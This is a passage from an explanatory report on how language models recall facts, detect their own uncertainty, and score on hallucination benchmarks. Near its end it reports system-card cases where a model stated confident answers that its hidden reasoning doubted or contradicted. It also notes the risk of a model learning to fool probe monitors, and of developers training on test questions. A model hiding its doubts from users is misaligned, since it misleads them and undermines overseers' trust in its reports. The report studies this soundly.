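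Yang and colleagues attribute the advantage to two features. The model learns from answers it writes itself, and the training lowers the probability of wrong answers as well as raising the probability of right ones. DPO used ready-made answer pairs, and rejection fine-tuning ignored the wrong answers. The comparison suggests that these features matter but doesn't prove it, because the methods also differ in other ways.

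### Where the extra right answers came from

To find out whether the models already had the facts, the researchers sampled 128 answers to each question from the untrained model. They then looked at the test questions for which its most probable answer was wrong. Training corrected about 52% of these errors when the right answer had appeared in 9 to 16 of the samples, and about 84% when it had appeared in at least 65. Training also corrected 6–13% of the errors for which the right answer had never appeared.

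Another test allowed up to 256 attempts per question. The trained models did as well with one or two attempts as the untrained ones did with 16 or 32, but the gap was much smaller at 256. Training therefore seems mainly to have made the models much more likely to give right answers they could already produce. Some of the untrained models' right answers over so many attempts must have been lucky guesses, so the narrowing overstates how much they had stored.

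The hardest training questions were the most useful. Questions that the untrained model had got wrong in all 128 samples made up about 18% of the training data, but training on them alone produced 83% of the full improvement. Training on an equally large set of questions that the model usually got right produced only 31%. During training, the model occasionally gave the right answer to a hard question, and the reward made that answer more likely. It's less clear why this helped with unrelated facts in the test. The model must have learned something general about answering, but these experiments do not show what.

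Some of the improvement may be in how the models phrase their answers. The researchers had people check 100 answers from before training and 100 from after it. The automatic judge accepted 45 of the earlier answers and 59 of the later ones, while the people accepted 56 and 64, a gain of 8 rather than 14. The judge never accepted an answer that the people rejected, but it wrongly rejected 11 of the earlier answers and only 5 of the later ones, probably because the later ones were easier to mark. The samples are too small to show how much of the gain on the full tests is real, but they suggest that the published figures overstate it.

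Ma and Hewitt found a clearer case of this. Their model's accuracy on TriviaQA rose by 27.1 percentage points when scored by exact match with the reference answer, but by only 9.9 points under a looser rule that allowed extra words.

### The limits of better recall

SimpleQA was the exception in Yang and colleagues' experiments. Llama's accuracy on it went from 5.4% to 4.7% after training, Qwen's from 4.2% to 3.9% and OLMo's from 3.6% to 4.3%, and no other training method made a real difference. The models generated five answers to each question during training. When a model is right about 5% of the time, most groups of five contain no right answer, so the model learns nothing from them. Training on the other datasets did not help much with SimpleQA either.

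These small models had probably never stored most of the answers. The same Llama model answered most of the SimpleQA questions that have a Wikipedia source after Lin and colleagues trained it on the source pages with Active Reading. Better recall can't replace that kind of training when a model hasn't stored the facts.

Even where reinforcement learning worked, the smaller models still got most of Natural Questions wrong. After training, Llama answered 46% of the questions correctly, OLMo 37% and Qwen 34%. Much larger models do better but still miss many questions. Ma and Hewitt found that GPT-5.2 with thinking answered 57–58% correctly, though they accepted only the listed answers, so some answers they marked wrong may have been right.

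Rewarding only correct answers also discourages abstention, as it did in the TruthRL experiments. If Llama answered every question in Natural Questions, as prompted, its net score rose from about −40 to −7. It gave many more right answers than before, but still more wrong answers than right.

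## Studies of whether models register their own ignorance

A model can abstain on the right questions only if its output or internal activity distinguishes the facts it has learned from those it lacks. Researchers have found signals that do this well for unfamiliar people and things but are much worse at catching errors about familiar subjects. Attempts to use these signals to prevent errors have had mixed results.

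### Probability and stated confidence

The signal that takes the least compute is the probability a model assigns to its own answer, which is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. This probability reflects uncertainty about the wording as well as the fact. A model that has learned where the Empire State Building is may split its probability between "NYC" and "New York City".

Another approach is to show the model a proposed answer, ask whether it is true, and measure the probability it gives to the word "True". Kadavath and colleagues tested this measure, called P(True), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). According to *Not One Belief* (2026), it was fairly well calibrated for large models on many tasks. *Not One Belief* also tested P(True) in conversations, where it still did well at ranking right answers above wrong ones. However, it barely changed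 when the user asked again or agreed, and changed mainly when the user contradicted the answer.

Most users see only a model's text, so they depend on the confidence it states. In small models, stated confidence is nearly useless. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) notes that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state close to the maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

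Larger models do better on *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which compared models by Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome. A perfect score is 0, and always stating 50% confidence gives 0.25. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, and GPT-5 scored between 0.117 and 0.141 depending on how much thinking it did. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model that was also among Google's newest, scored 0.367. The Brier score also improves when a confident model gets more answers right, so part of the larger models' advantage may come from accuracy rather than better judgement of their own answers.

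Strong models can still be overconfident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested agents on questions that require more than recall. GPT-5.6 Sol put almost all its answers in the top confidence band, averaging about 98%, and was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried and close to calibrated otherwise. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) found a far wider gap between confidence and success in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, which gave a version of the GPT model 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. The model estimated its chance of resolving each one at 62% on average, and it resolved 10%. Predicting success at research is a different task from judging a recalled fact, so this result is only weak evidence about recall.

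### Semantic entropy

When a model is asked the same question several times, its answers tend to vary more if it is guessing than if it has learned the fact. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Farquhar and colleagues developed in 2023 and 2024, measures this variation by meaning rather than wording.

*HalluScan* (2026) sets out the calculation. The model answers the same question K times, with some randomness in its choice of words. A second model then compares the answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. If p₁ is the share of answers in the first group, p₂ the share in the second, and so on, the semantic entropy is

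H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Dividing by ln K gives a score between 0 and 1.

Suppose we ask a model ten times where an obscure painter was born. Six answers mean Lyon, three mean Lille and one means Nantes. The entropy is 0.6 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.1 × 2.30, or about 0.90. The table compares this with two extreme cases.

| Ten answers | Semantic entropy | Score from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All Lyon, in ten different wordings | 0 | 0 |
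| Six Lyon, three Lille, one Nantes | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| Ten different cities | 2.30 | 1 |

A method that compared only the wording would have given the first case a score of 1, although the model never wavered.

The calculation never uses the correct answer. If the painter was born in Lille and the model answers Lyon all ten times, the score is still 0. Semantic entropy therefore detects guesses but not well-learned falsehoods. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) found this weakness in several uncertainty-based detectors. Their scores distinguished consistent answers from inconsistent ones much better than right answers from wrong ones.

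Generating many answers to every question also takes a lot of computation. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) reduced the number of answers needed by 41% on average, and *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) avoided generating multiple answers by estimating the same uncertainty from the model's internal activity.

### Probes and hidden knowledge

As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from hidden states. The usual kind is linear and computes

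score = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the hidden state, w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant and σ is an S-shaped function that turns the result into a probability. To build a probe for correctness, researchers collect right and wrong answers, record the hidden states and fit w and b. The language model itself doesn't change. A probe can pick up information that the model does not use when it answers.

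*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) used probes to test whether models hold more factual knowledge than their output reveals. It defined knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs of right and wrong answers in which a scoring method ranks the right answer higher. When the question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its model number with a BMW engine, two of the six candidate answers were right and four were wrong, which makes eight pairs. Gemma 2 9B's answer probabilities ranked three pairs correctly, P(True) ranked five and the probe ranked all eight.

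The full test had about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, with up to 1,000 sampled answers each. Across three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the probe scored on average 40% higher than the best output-based method. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. These are relative differences in how well each method ranked answers, and do not mean that the models held 40% more facts than they could state.

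Some of the gap may also come from the probe's training, because the researchers trained it on labelled answers to other questions about the same four kinds of fact but did not train the output-based measures this way. But in 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced that answer in 1,000 attempts, which is hard to explain by small differences in scoring.

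This hidden knowledge is difficult to use. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest out of 1,000 raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, compared with 22.0% for choosing the most common answer. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the right answer had always been among the candidates. A probe can only rank answers the model generates, so most of this potential gain depends on the model recalling the right answer more often. The gap differs from the one in WikiProfile, where models could write the missing fact themselves when given the start of the article.

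### Familiar names and refusals

Models also seem to register how much they have learned about a subject. *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?* (2025) asked models to recall every diary entry by a given person, which requires them to stop after the last one. All the models it tested could do this if they were large enough.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for the internal signal behind such behaviour. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state down into a few active components, or features, from a large dictionary. Researchers can often match a feature to a recognisable concept. The team asked small Gemma models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labelled a subject known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got them all wrong.

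One feature was active almost only for known subjects and another almost only for unknown ones, across all four types. The "known" feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and the "unknown" feature to the misspelt "Michael Joordan". The features were clearest in the middle layers, and the researchers found similar ones in a Llama model.

The researchers then changed the strength of the features to see whether the model's answers changed. Boosting the "unknown" feature made Gemma 2 2B decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown subjects, and could make it decline a question about a famous player. Removing that feature from the weights sharply reduced refusals. When they boosted the "known" feature, the model gave a false answer about Wilson Brown, a made-up player it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in larger models.

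Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic used circuit tracing and also found features of this kind that affect whether a model answers or abstains (cited in Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025, *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*). Their work suggested that an assistant declines to answer by default, and that it can hallucinate when a familiar name switches the refusal off. For example, if the model recognises a scientist's name but has not learned the scientist's birthday, it may make one up.

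The Gemma results only partly fit this account. Boosting the "known" feature reduced refusals slightly, while the "unknown" feature had a large effect in both directions. In that model, refusal seems to depend more on unfamiliarity switching it on than on familiarity switching it off. Either way, the signal reflects familiarity with the subject of the question, and a model can be familiar with a subject without having stored the fact being asked for.

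Ferrando and colleagues also found a separate feature that predicted wrong answers with an AUC of 0.73 when the model did not decline to answer. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher doubt score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

### Unfamiliarity and falsehood

A model might complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because the two names often occur together. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tested whether internal signals can catch errors of this kind. They gave two small models 12,293 sentences to complete, then blocked the flow of information from the subject's name and measured how much the prediction changed. They classed a wrong answer as associated with the subject if it depended on the name more than the average right answer did, and as unassociated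 otherwise.

The table gives the AUC for telling each kind of error from right answers in Llama 3 8B.

| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Hidden state at the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention to the subject's name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

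Page views, which contain no information from inside the model, detected unassociated errors almost as well as the hidden states did. Much of what looks like a model registering its own ignorance may therefore reflect how well known the subject is. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) likewise describes its internal measure as a measure of familiarity rather than truth.

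The attention result follows partly from how the researchers sorted the errors, but the weak results for answer probability and hidden states do not. Still, 0.69 is better than chance, and the probe in the Volvo example ranked the right company first despite the model's strong preference for BMW. Hidden states seem to carry some information about truth itself, though too little to rely on.

Associated errors made up only 16% of Llama's errors overall, but about 29% of its errors on the most popular subjects and about 1% on the least popular. They may therefore be more common in ordinary use, where people often ask about well-known subjects, than in tests of obscure facts.

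The same weakness appears when models are trained to abstain. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to decline 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated errors and to keep its right answers to 1,000 others. On new questions, it declined 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors, 28% of those that had led to associated errors, and 29.5% of those it had previously answered correctly. It was therefore no more likely to withhold an associated error than a right answer. Training on associated errors instead raised the refusal rate for questions that had led to such errors only to 33%.

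### Whether probes work on new topics

Developers can't label examples from every subject, so a useful probe has to work on topics outside its training data. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) trained probes on one set of questions to predict whether a model's answers were correct, then tested them on two other sets. It compared the probes with a rule that always guesses "correct" or "incorrect", whichever is more common. The probes for a Llama model beat this rule by 18.9 percentage points on the set they were trained for and by 15.2 points on the other sets. The probes for Gemma and Qwen models did worse than the rule on average on the other sets.

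How well errors can be detected also depends on the method and the subject. *TriLens* (2026), which measures uncertainty at each layer of the model, had an average AUC of 0.91 on the benchmark used for training and 0.85 on others, while an older probe fell from 0.78 to 0.68. For the most serious errors, the best measures in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) reached an AUC of 0.92 in maths but 0.75 in history.

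A small change in the form of a statement can make a probe fail. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements and tested them on versions containing "not". In early layers the probes got these backwards, classifying true statements as false, but the problem disappeared in the middle layers. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested whether well-known truth probes only recognise wording. In one transfer test, a classifier that used only the words scored 0.50, no better than chance, while the probes scored 0.96 and 0.99. But probes trained on statements that one number is larger than another scored only 0.07 and 0.55 on "smaller than" statements.

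Training probes on more varied data can help them detect falsehoods. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained on one type of truth worked on four others but missed false statements that a model made to please a user. Probes trained on all the types together worked on every type. This suggests that a general truth probe may be possible, but a developer would need examples of each type of error in advance.

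### Catching false claims as the model writes

Obeso and colleagues trained probes to flag false names, dates and citations as a model writes. Claude labelled the training examples using web search, and agreed with a human annotator on 84% of a sample of 50. On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, a linear probe had an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy. Adding small trainable components to the model raised the probe's AUC to 0.90. At a setting that flagged 10% of the true items, this improved probe caught only about 70% of the false ones.

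A probe trained on one model was nearly as good at flagging errors in text written by another model. It must have been responding to the text itself, or to what its own model had learned about the names in it, rather than to uncertainty in the model that wrote the text. A high AUC therefore doesn't prove that a model registers its own ignorance, although the probe may be just as useful to a developer.

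Obeso and colleagues also used the probes to make models abstain on SimpleQA. Whenever a token's score passed a threshold, the system stopped the answer and replaced it with "I don't know". Without this, the 70-billion-parameter model attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of its answers right. Stricter thresholds made its remaining answers more accurate, but meaningfully reducing false answers also removed about half the right ones, which the researchers consider impractical. A smaller model trained with TruthRL's penalty for wrong answers lost far fewer right answers, though it was tested on different questions.

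*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), from the company Goodfire, used probes to correct false claims as well as detect them. One probe marked each factual claim in a long answer by Gemma 3 12B, and another estimated the chance that it was false. If that chance was high, the model had to keep, retract or correct the claim. Two more probes scored its retractions and corrections, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring ones more likely. The probes read the hidden states of a frozen copy of the original model, to make it harder for the model in training to learn to fool them. Scoring this way cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for scoring by a large model with web search.

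The full system reduced false claims by 58%. Of this, 10 percentage points came from the trained model's own answers and 13 from retracting or correcting false claims. The other 35 came from inserting these retractions and corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, after which the model made fewer new errors. With the untrained model, the monitor and inserted changes reduced false claims by about 31%, so much of the benefit did not depend on reinforcement learning.

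The system did not achieve this mainly by making fewer factual claims, since the number per answer fell only from 63.6 to 59.1. But the monitor caught just 56% of the false claims, and the model mishandled 42% of those. Gemini 2.5 Pro both labelled the probes' training data and judged the final answers, so any systematic mistakes it made could have inflated the result.

### Doubts that do not reach the answer

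A model may also express doubt in its thinking and leave it out of its answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. Anthropic used another Claude model to summarise about 1.5 million episodes from the last phase of training, then examined some of the transcripts in full. In one, Opus 5 was given a visual puzzle about a folded cube. It guessed in its thinking that the answer to such puzzles is usually B, but told the user that B was the only option consistent with the shape. More rarely, Opus 5 gave an answer slightly different from the one it had settled on in its thinking.

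Anthropic gives no rate for these cases, and most involved maths, so they are weak evidence about how often Opus 5 hides doubts about recalled facts. The company also used a tool that translates the model's internal activity into short descriptions, some of which indicated that the model represented invented facts as fabrications while writing them. These findings came largely from an early version of the model and from transcripts that monitors had flagged, and the tool's descriptions may be wrong.

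Other experiments suggest why a model might not report uncertainty that it registers internally. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites Miao and Ungar (2026), who found that a model's internal signals for calibration and for stated confidence lie in unrelated directions. The confidence a model states may therefore depend little on the signal that best predicts its errors. Better probes alone would not make such a model report its uncertainty more accurately. Developers would also need to reward it for doing so, or use a probe's output directly to determine whether it answers.

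## How often released models state false facts

A model's internal signs of uncertainty are useful only if they affect its answers, and released models differ greatly in this. On hard questions without search, about 7% of the answers Google's Gemini 4 Carbon gives are wrong, compared with about 24% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, even though Fable 5.1 gets more questions right. Models have improved a lot since late 2025, some mainly by storing more facts and others mainly by declining to answer more often.

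### The leaders in November 2026

At the start of November 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Gemini 4 Carbon first on AA-Omniscience 1.1 with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. Gemini 4 Argon, another Google model, had the lowest hallucination rate at 4%, followed by Carbon at 11%. Some news reports give Carbon's rate as 4.2%, which conflicts with the benchmark's page.

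The list omits Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which are newer. A Ukrainian news report, 24tv.ua's *Anthropic випустила нову модель Claude Fable, яка обійшла GPT-6 Astra*, says Fable 5.2 hallucinates less than several earlier Claude models but gives no closed-book score.

None of these measures is the share of a model's answers that are wrong, but simple algebra supplies it. Fable 5.1 got 68% of the questions right and had a net score of 46, so it got 22% wrong. For Carbon, call the accuracy a. The share of wrong answers is a − 54, because the net score is 54. It is also 11% of everything the model did not get right, so

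a − 54 = 0.11 × (100 − a)

This gives an accuracy of about 58.6% and 4.6% wrong answers.

| Measure | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | 5% | 22% |
| Abstained or partly right | 37% | 10% |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | 69% |
| Net score | 54 | 46 |
| Error rate among answers given | 7% | 24% |

Carbon's first three figures add up to 101% because of rounding. The last row leaves out partly right answers. Counting them as answers would probably lower the error rates by less than one percentage point.

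On 1,000 such questions, Fable 5.1 would give about 94 more right answers than Carbon and 174 more wrong ones. Fable 5.1 is the better choice only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about 54% of the benefit from a right one. If a wrong answer loses three points, Carbon scores 45 and Fable 5.1 scores 2.

Carbon must be fairly good at withholding answers that are likely to be wrong. About 93% of the answers it gives are right. If it withheld answers at random, it would get about the same share right when answering every question, but no model has got more than 68% of the whole test right. How many right answers Carbon also withholds is unknown, because measuring that would require running it on the same questions with an instruction to guess.

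A model can have a low hallucination rate and still not be useful. Argon's net score was outside the top three, so it was at most 46. Since its hallucination rate was 4%, its accuracy was below about 49%. Artificial Analysis reported that MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate on the original version of the test, at 1%. A model that small holds few facts, so it probably reached 1% by declining to answer nearly every question.

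A model with a fairly low hallucination rate can still give mostly wrong answers. In their first results, from November 2025, Jackson and colleagues found that Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%. It therefore answered about 22% of all questions incorrectly, which made 58% of its answers wrong. It declined most of the questions it could not answer, but there were so many of these that its errors still outnumbered its correct answers.

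Small differences between the leading models may be due to chance, because the choice of questions gives each net score a margin of error of two or three points either way on a test of 3,000 questions. Carbon's eight-point lead over Fable 5.1 is probably real, but the two-point gap between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 may not be. The overall score also doesn't show how models differ by subject. In the first results, the top models in the six fields came from three different companies.

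### From November 2025 to September 2026

Results on the original version of the test span most of a year, but they aren't comparable with the scores above. The next table shows them for some of the leading models. The figures for the first two models come from Jackson and colleagues, those for the third from The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, and the rest from later results by Artificial Analysis. The shares of wrong answers and the last two columns are calculated from the published accuracy and either the net score or the hallucination rate.

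| Model | Results from | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Error rate among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 46% |
| GPT-5 (high) | November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 53% | 40% | 7% | 43% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | First half of 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Mid-2026 | 61% | 24% | 15% | 28% |
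| Claude Fable 5 | Mid-2026 | 65% | 22% | 13% | 25% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 26% |

Anthropic's best models became more reliable mainly by getting more questions right. Between Claude 4.1 Opus and Fable 5, right answers rose by 29 percentage points, wrong answers fell by 9, and abstentions and partial answers fell by 20. The share of its answers that were wrong nearly halved, but Fable 5 was not more careful, and its hallucination rate was higher, at 64% against 49%. When Fable 5 came out in June, Artificial Analysis (2026) likewise attributed its record net score to accuracy rather than a low hallucination rate.

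Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy in November 2025, but it almost never abstained, and its hallucination rate was 88%. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, raised the net score from 13 to 33. Three other entries took the top places for accuracy with 56% or 57%, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy was at most 56%. Its wrong answers must therefore have fallen from Gemini 3 Pro's 40% or so of all questions to about 23% or less, and most of that drop came from abstentions or partial answers.

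Carbon seems to have gone much further in the same direction, though its scores come from the newer version of the test. Fable 5.1 was tested on both versions, and its hallucination rate differed by only about four points (73% and 69%). One model is weak evidence, but the change of test is unlikely to explain much of the drop from 88% for Gemini 3 Pro to 11% for Carbon.

OpenAI's models guessed more often for several generations before they improved. Their hallucination rate rose from 81% for GPT-5 to about 86% for GPT-5.5 and 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that it then fell to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points. The models ran with different amounts of thinking, which may partly explain the early rise.

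Most of the fall in Astra's wrong answers came from abstaining. If GPT-5.6 Sol got 56% of the questions right, it got about 40% wrong, and Astra got 60% right and 20% wrong. The four extra points of accuracy would account for only about four of the 20 points by which wrong answers fell. That proportion hardly changes if Sol's accuracy was anywhere between 50% and 60%. Even so, Astra didn't lose right answers overall, unlike the small models that researchers trained with a penalty for errors, which lost a few.

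Differences of a few points between results from different months may come from changes in the testing. Gemini 3 Pro's listed accuracy was 53% at launch and 56% in a later table for the same version of the test. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) updated several of its tests, including AA-Omniscience, and reported that more robust grading had raised scores slightly.

The figures for Claude Opus 5 differ by more. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it a hallucination rate of 50% at its launch in July, but the accuracy and net score in a later table imply about 62%. A different thinking setting might explain this. Inconsistencies of this size can't explain the largest changes, such as Astra's 41-point drop.

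### Answering more without knowing more

A model can set an accuracy record just by guessing more often, as Claude Fable 5.1 did in September 2026. Its accuracy on the original test was 67.2%, up from 65.4% for Fable 5, but its hallucination rate also rose, from 63.6% to 72.6% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Multiplying each hallucination rate by the share of questions the model did not get right shows that wrong answers rose from 22.0% to 23.8% of all questions.

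Right and wrong answers each rose by 1.8 percentage points, so the net score stayed at about 43. Fable 5.1 attempted about 36 more questions per thousand, and its totals changed as if it had got half of them right. A model could produce this result without learning any new facts, by starting to answer questions on which it was about 50% confident. If each error lost three points instead of one, the score would fall from −0.6 to −4.2.

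Anthropic found the same pattern in its own tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, which 24tv.ua's account suggests shares an architecture with Fable 5.1 but has fewer restrictions. Anthropic reports in the system card that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on closed-book questions, gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and had a slightly lower net score. The newer model therefore looks better or worse at recalling facts depending on whether one counts only right answers or only wrong ones.

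Opus 5 changed in a similar way, but with a clearer gain. Its accuracy was seven points higher than that of its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and its hallucination rate was 14 points higher, but right answers still rose by more than wrong ones. If Opus 5's accuracy was 61% when Artificial Analysis tested it for launch, wrong answers rose from about 17% to about 20% of all questions, and about 70% of the extra answers were right. That would still be too unreliable for a user with a strict threshold.

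Thinking for longer made little difference to the leading models' net scores. On the original test, Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra 44 at its "high" setting and 43 at the more expensive "xhigh". Opus 5 gained two points at its highest setting. Thinking helped much more in the experiments on recall, but the comparison there was with no thinking.

Some scores also belong to a product rather than a single model. When Anthropic's safety checks flag a request to Fable, its service passes the request to an Opus model. On AA-Omniscience, Opus 4.8 answered 9% of the questions put to Fable 5. Opus 4.8 was less accurate, so Fable 5 alone might have scored higher, perhaps by one point.

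### Developers' own figures

Developers also publish results from their own tests, which usually can't be compared with an outside tester's. In *SimpleQA Verified*, for example, Google's researchers report an F-score of 55.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the leader in 2025. An F-score can't be lower than accuracy, so the model answered at most 55.6% of the questions correctly. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model answered 70.2% correctly on the same test in 2026. Its accuracy was therefore at least 14.6 points higher if both companies used similar instructions, which greatly affect scores on this test. The 70.2% figure doesn't show how often Mythos Preview answered wrongly rather than declining to answer.

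In the same summary, Mythos Preview scores 70.8% on AA-Omniscience, higher than Artificial Analysis has measured for any model since. Anthropic ran this test itself, and its choice of questions, instructions and grader could easily change the score by several points, so the gap doesn't mean that later Claude models hold fewer facts.

Another of Anthropic's tests, 100Q-Hard, does separate errors from abstentions. Mythos Preview answered 60.1% of the questions correctly, compared with 41% for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview abstained on another 12.9%. If its answers to the remaining 27% were wrong, then 31% of the answers it gave were wrong.

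OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant makes 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims. This reduction is hard to interpret without the starting rate, because it could mean a fall from 20% to 9.5% or from 2% to 0.95%. Many people could rely on a model with a 0.95% error rate without checking its claims, but nobody should do so at 9.5%. A model can also make fewer false claims by giving shorter answers. If it makes half as many claims and gets the same share wrong, it makes 50% fewer false claims. Some methods in the long-answer experiments reduced errors partly in this way. A useful report would give the number of true and false claims per answer before and after, and state whether the model could search.

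### Recall compared with search

Search makes models much more accurate, but the size of the improvement depends on the task. With search tools, models answer almost every question on SimpleQA Verified correctly, because a web page usually states the short answer needed. Models with search do much worse on HalluHard, a harder test from researchers at EPFL in Switzerland and two institutes in Germany.

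HalluHard has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. HalluHard checks whether each source the tested model cites exists (reference grounding) and whether the source supports the claim (content grounding). A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination.

The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* gives these results for two leading models of the time.

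| Model | Hallucination rate without search | With search | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 60% | about 30% | about 50% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 53.8% | 38.2% | 29% |

This hallucination rate differs from AA-Omniscience's, which excludes right answers. It also counts a true claim as a hallucination if the cited source doesn't support it, so it isn't the share of statements that are false. Someone who only wants the fact would meet fewer errors than these rates suggest, but a lawyer who needs a valid citation has reason to care about the unsupported claims too.

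GPT-5.2 did better than Opus 4.5 without search but worse with it. A model's reliability without search is therefore a poor guide to its reliability with search, at least when comparing models this close together. Using search well requires other skills, such as choosing what to look up and reporting it accurately.

On the research questions, the share of Opus 4.5's references that failed the first check fell from 38.6% to 7% with search, and the share of content errors fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. The fall in content errors was larger in percentage points (54 against 32) and smaller only as a proportion (65% against 82%), although The Decoder describes it as much smaller. Once the model could search, content errors were about four times as common as reference errors. The typical remaining error was a real source cited for a claim it did not support. Storing more facts in the weights would not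 directly fix this, because the model already has the document and misreports it.

Without search, larger models had lower error rates. GPT-5-nano's was 85.1% and GPT-5's was 71.8%, while Claude Haiku's was 79.5%, Sonnet's 65.6% and Opus's 60%. Thinking lowered the rates overall, but thinking longer did not necessarily help, because models that did so wrote more detailed answers with more claims that could be wrong. DeepSeek's thinking model did no better than its non-thinking one.

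These models are now several generations old, and AA-Omniscience suggests that newer ones make fewer errors from memory. Finding out whether the gap between answering from memory and answering with search has narrowed would require running HalluHard on current models.

The two approaches also work together, since a model that can detect when it lacks a fact can search for it. If each model searched only on questions it would otherwise have left unanswered or only partly answered, and every search succeeded, the AA-Omniscience 1.1 results suggest that Carbon would be right on about 95% of the questions and Fable 5.1 on 78%. The remaining errors would be confident wrong answers, which neither model would look up. Fable 5.1 could close the gap by searching for almost everything, but that would take more time and money.

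In a related argument, Jackson and colleagues say that small models such as Claude 4.5 Haiku may be particularly suitable for use with tools because Haiku declines so many questions. This argument holds for the questions Haiku declines, but more than half of the answers it did give were wrong, so a system that relied on it to decide when to search would still pass on many false answers.

### Which remedies produced the gains

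Developers seldom disclose which training change made a model more reliable. A model's shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions give some clues, because in controlled experiments penalizing errors mainly made models abstain more often, while other remedies raised accuracy.

The change from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro looks most like the effect of a penalty. So does the change from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, though a penalty alone would probably not have raised Astra's accuracy. The long rise in accuracy from Claude 4.1 Opus to Fable 5 looks like added knowledge, better recall or both. These are only resemblances, because a company may change a model's size, training data and post-training all at once, and many combinations of changes could produce the same scores.

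Size probably explains part of the rise in accuracy, but it may not explain all of it. Artificial Analysis took Gemini 3 Pro's lead in 2025 as a sign that it was a very large model, and said the difference in knowledge between Opus 5 and Fable 5 was what it expected from their sizes. But on *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, open models with ten times as many parameters scored about 16 points higher in accuracy. At that rate, the 29-point rise from Claude 4.1 Opus to Fable 5 would require a model about 65 times as large, which is hard to believe after less than a year. Either accuracy rises faster with size on AA-Omniscience, or better data and better recall contributed a good deal. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing the two models' sizes, though an experiment that changed one factor at a time would be better evidence.

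The scores don't compare any released model with an otherwise identical one trained on uncleaned data, so they don't show whether deduplicating or cleaning the training data reduced false answers.

### Incentives to do well on the test

A developer can raise a model's score without making the model more reliable elsewhere, most simply by training it on the test questions. Artificial Analysis published a sample of these questions in version 1.1 of the test. At its release, 86 models scored almost the same on the public questions as on the private ones, with an average difference of 0.2 points. That can't rule out training on the test, because the public questions had only just appeared, but it does provide a baseline. If a later model does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, its developer has probably trained on them, deliberately or not.

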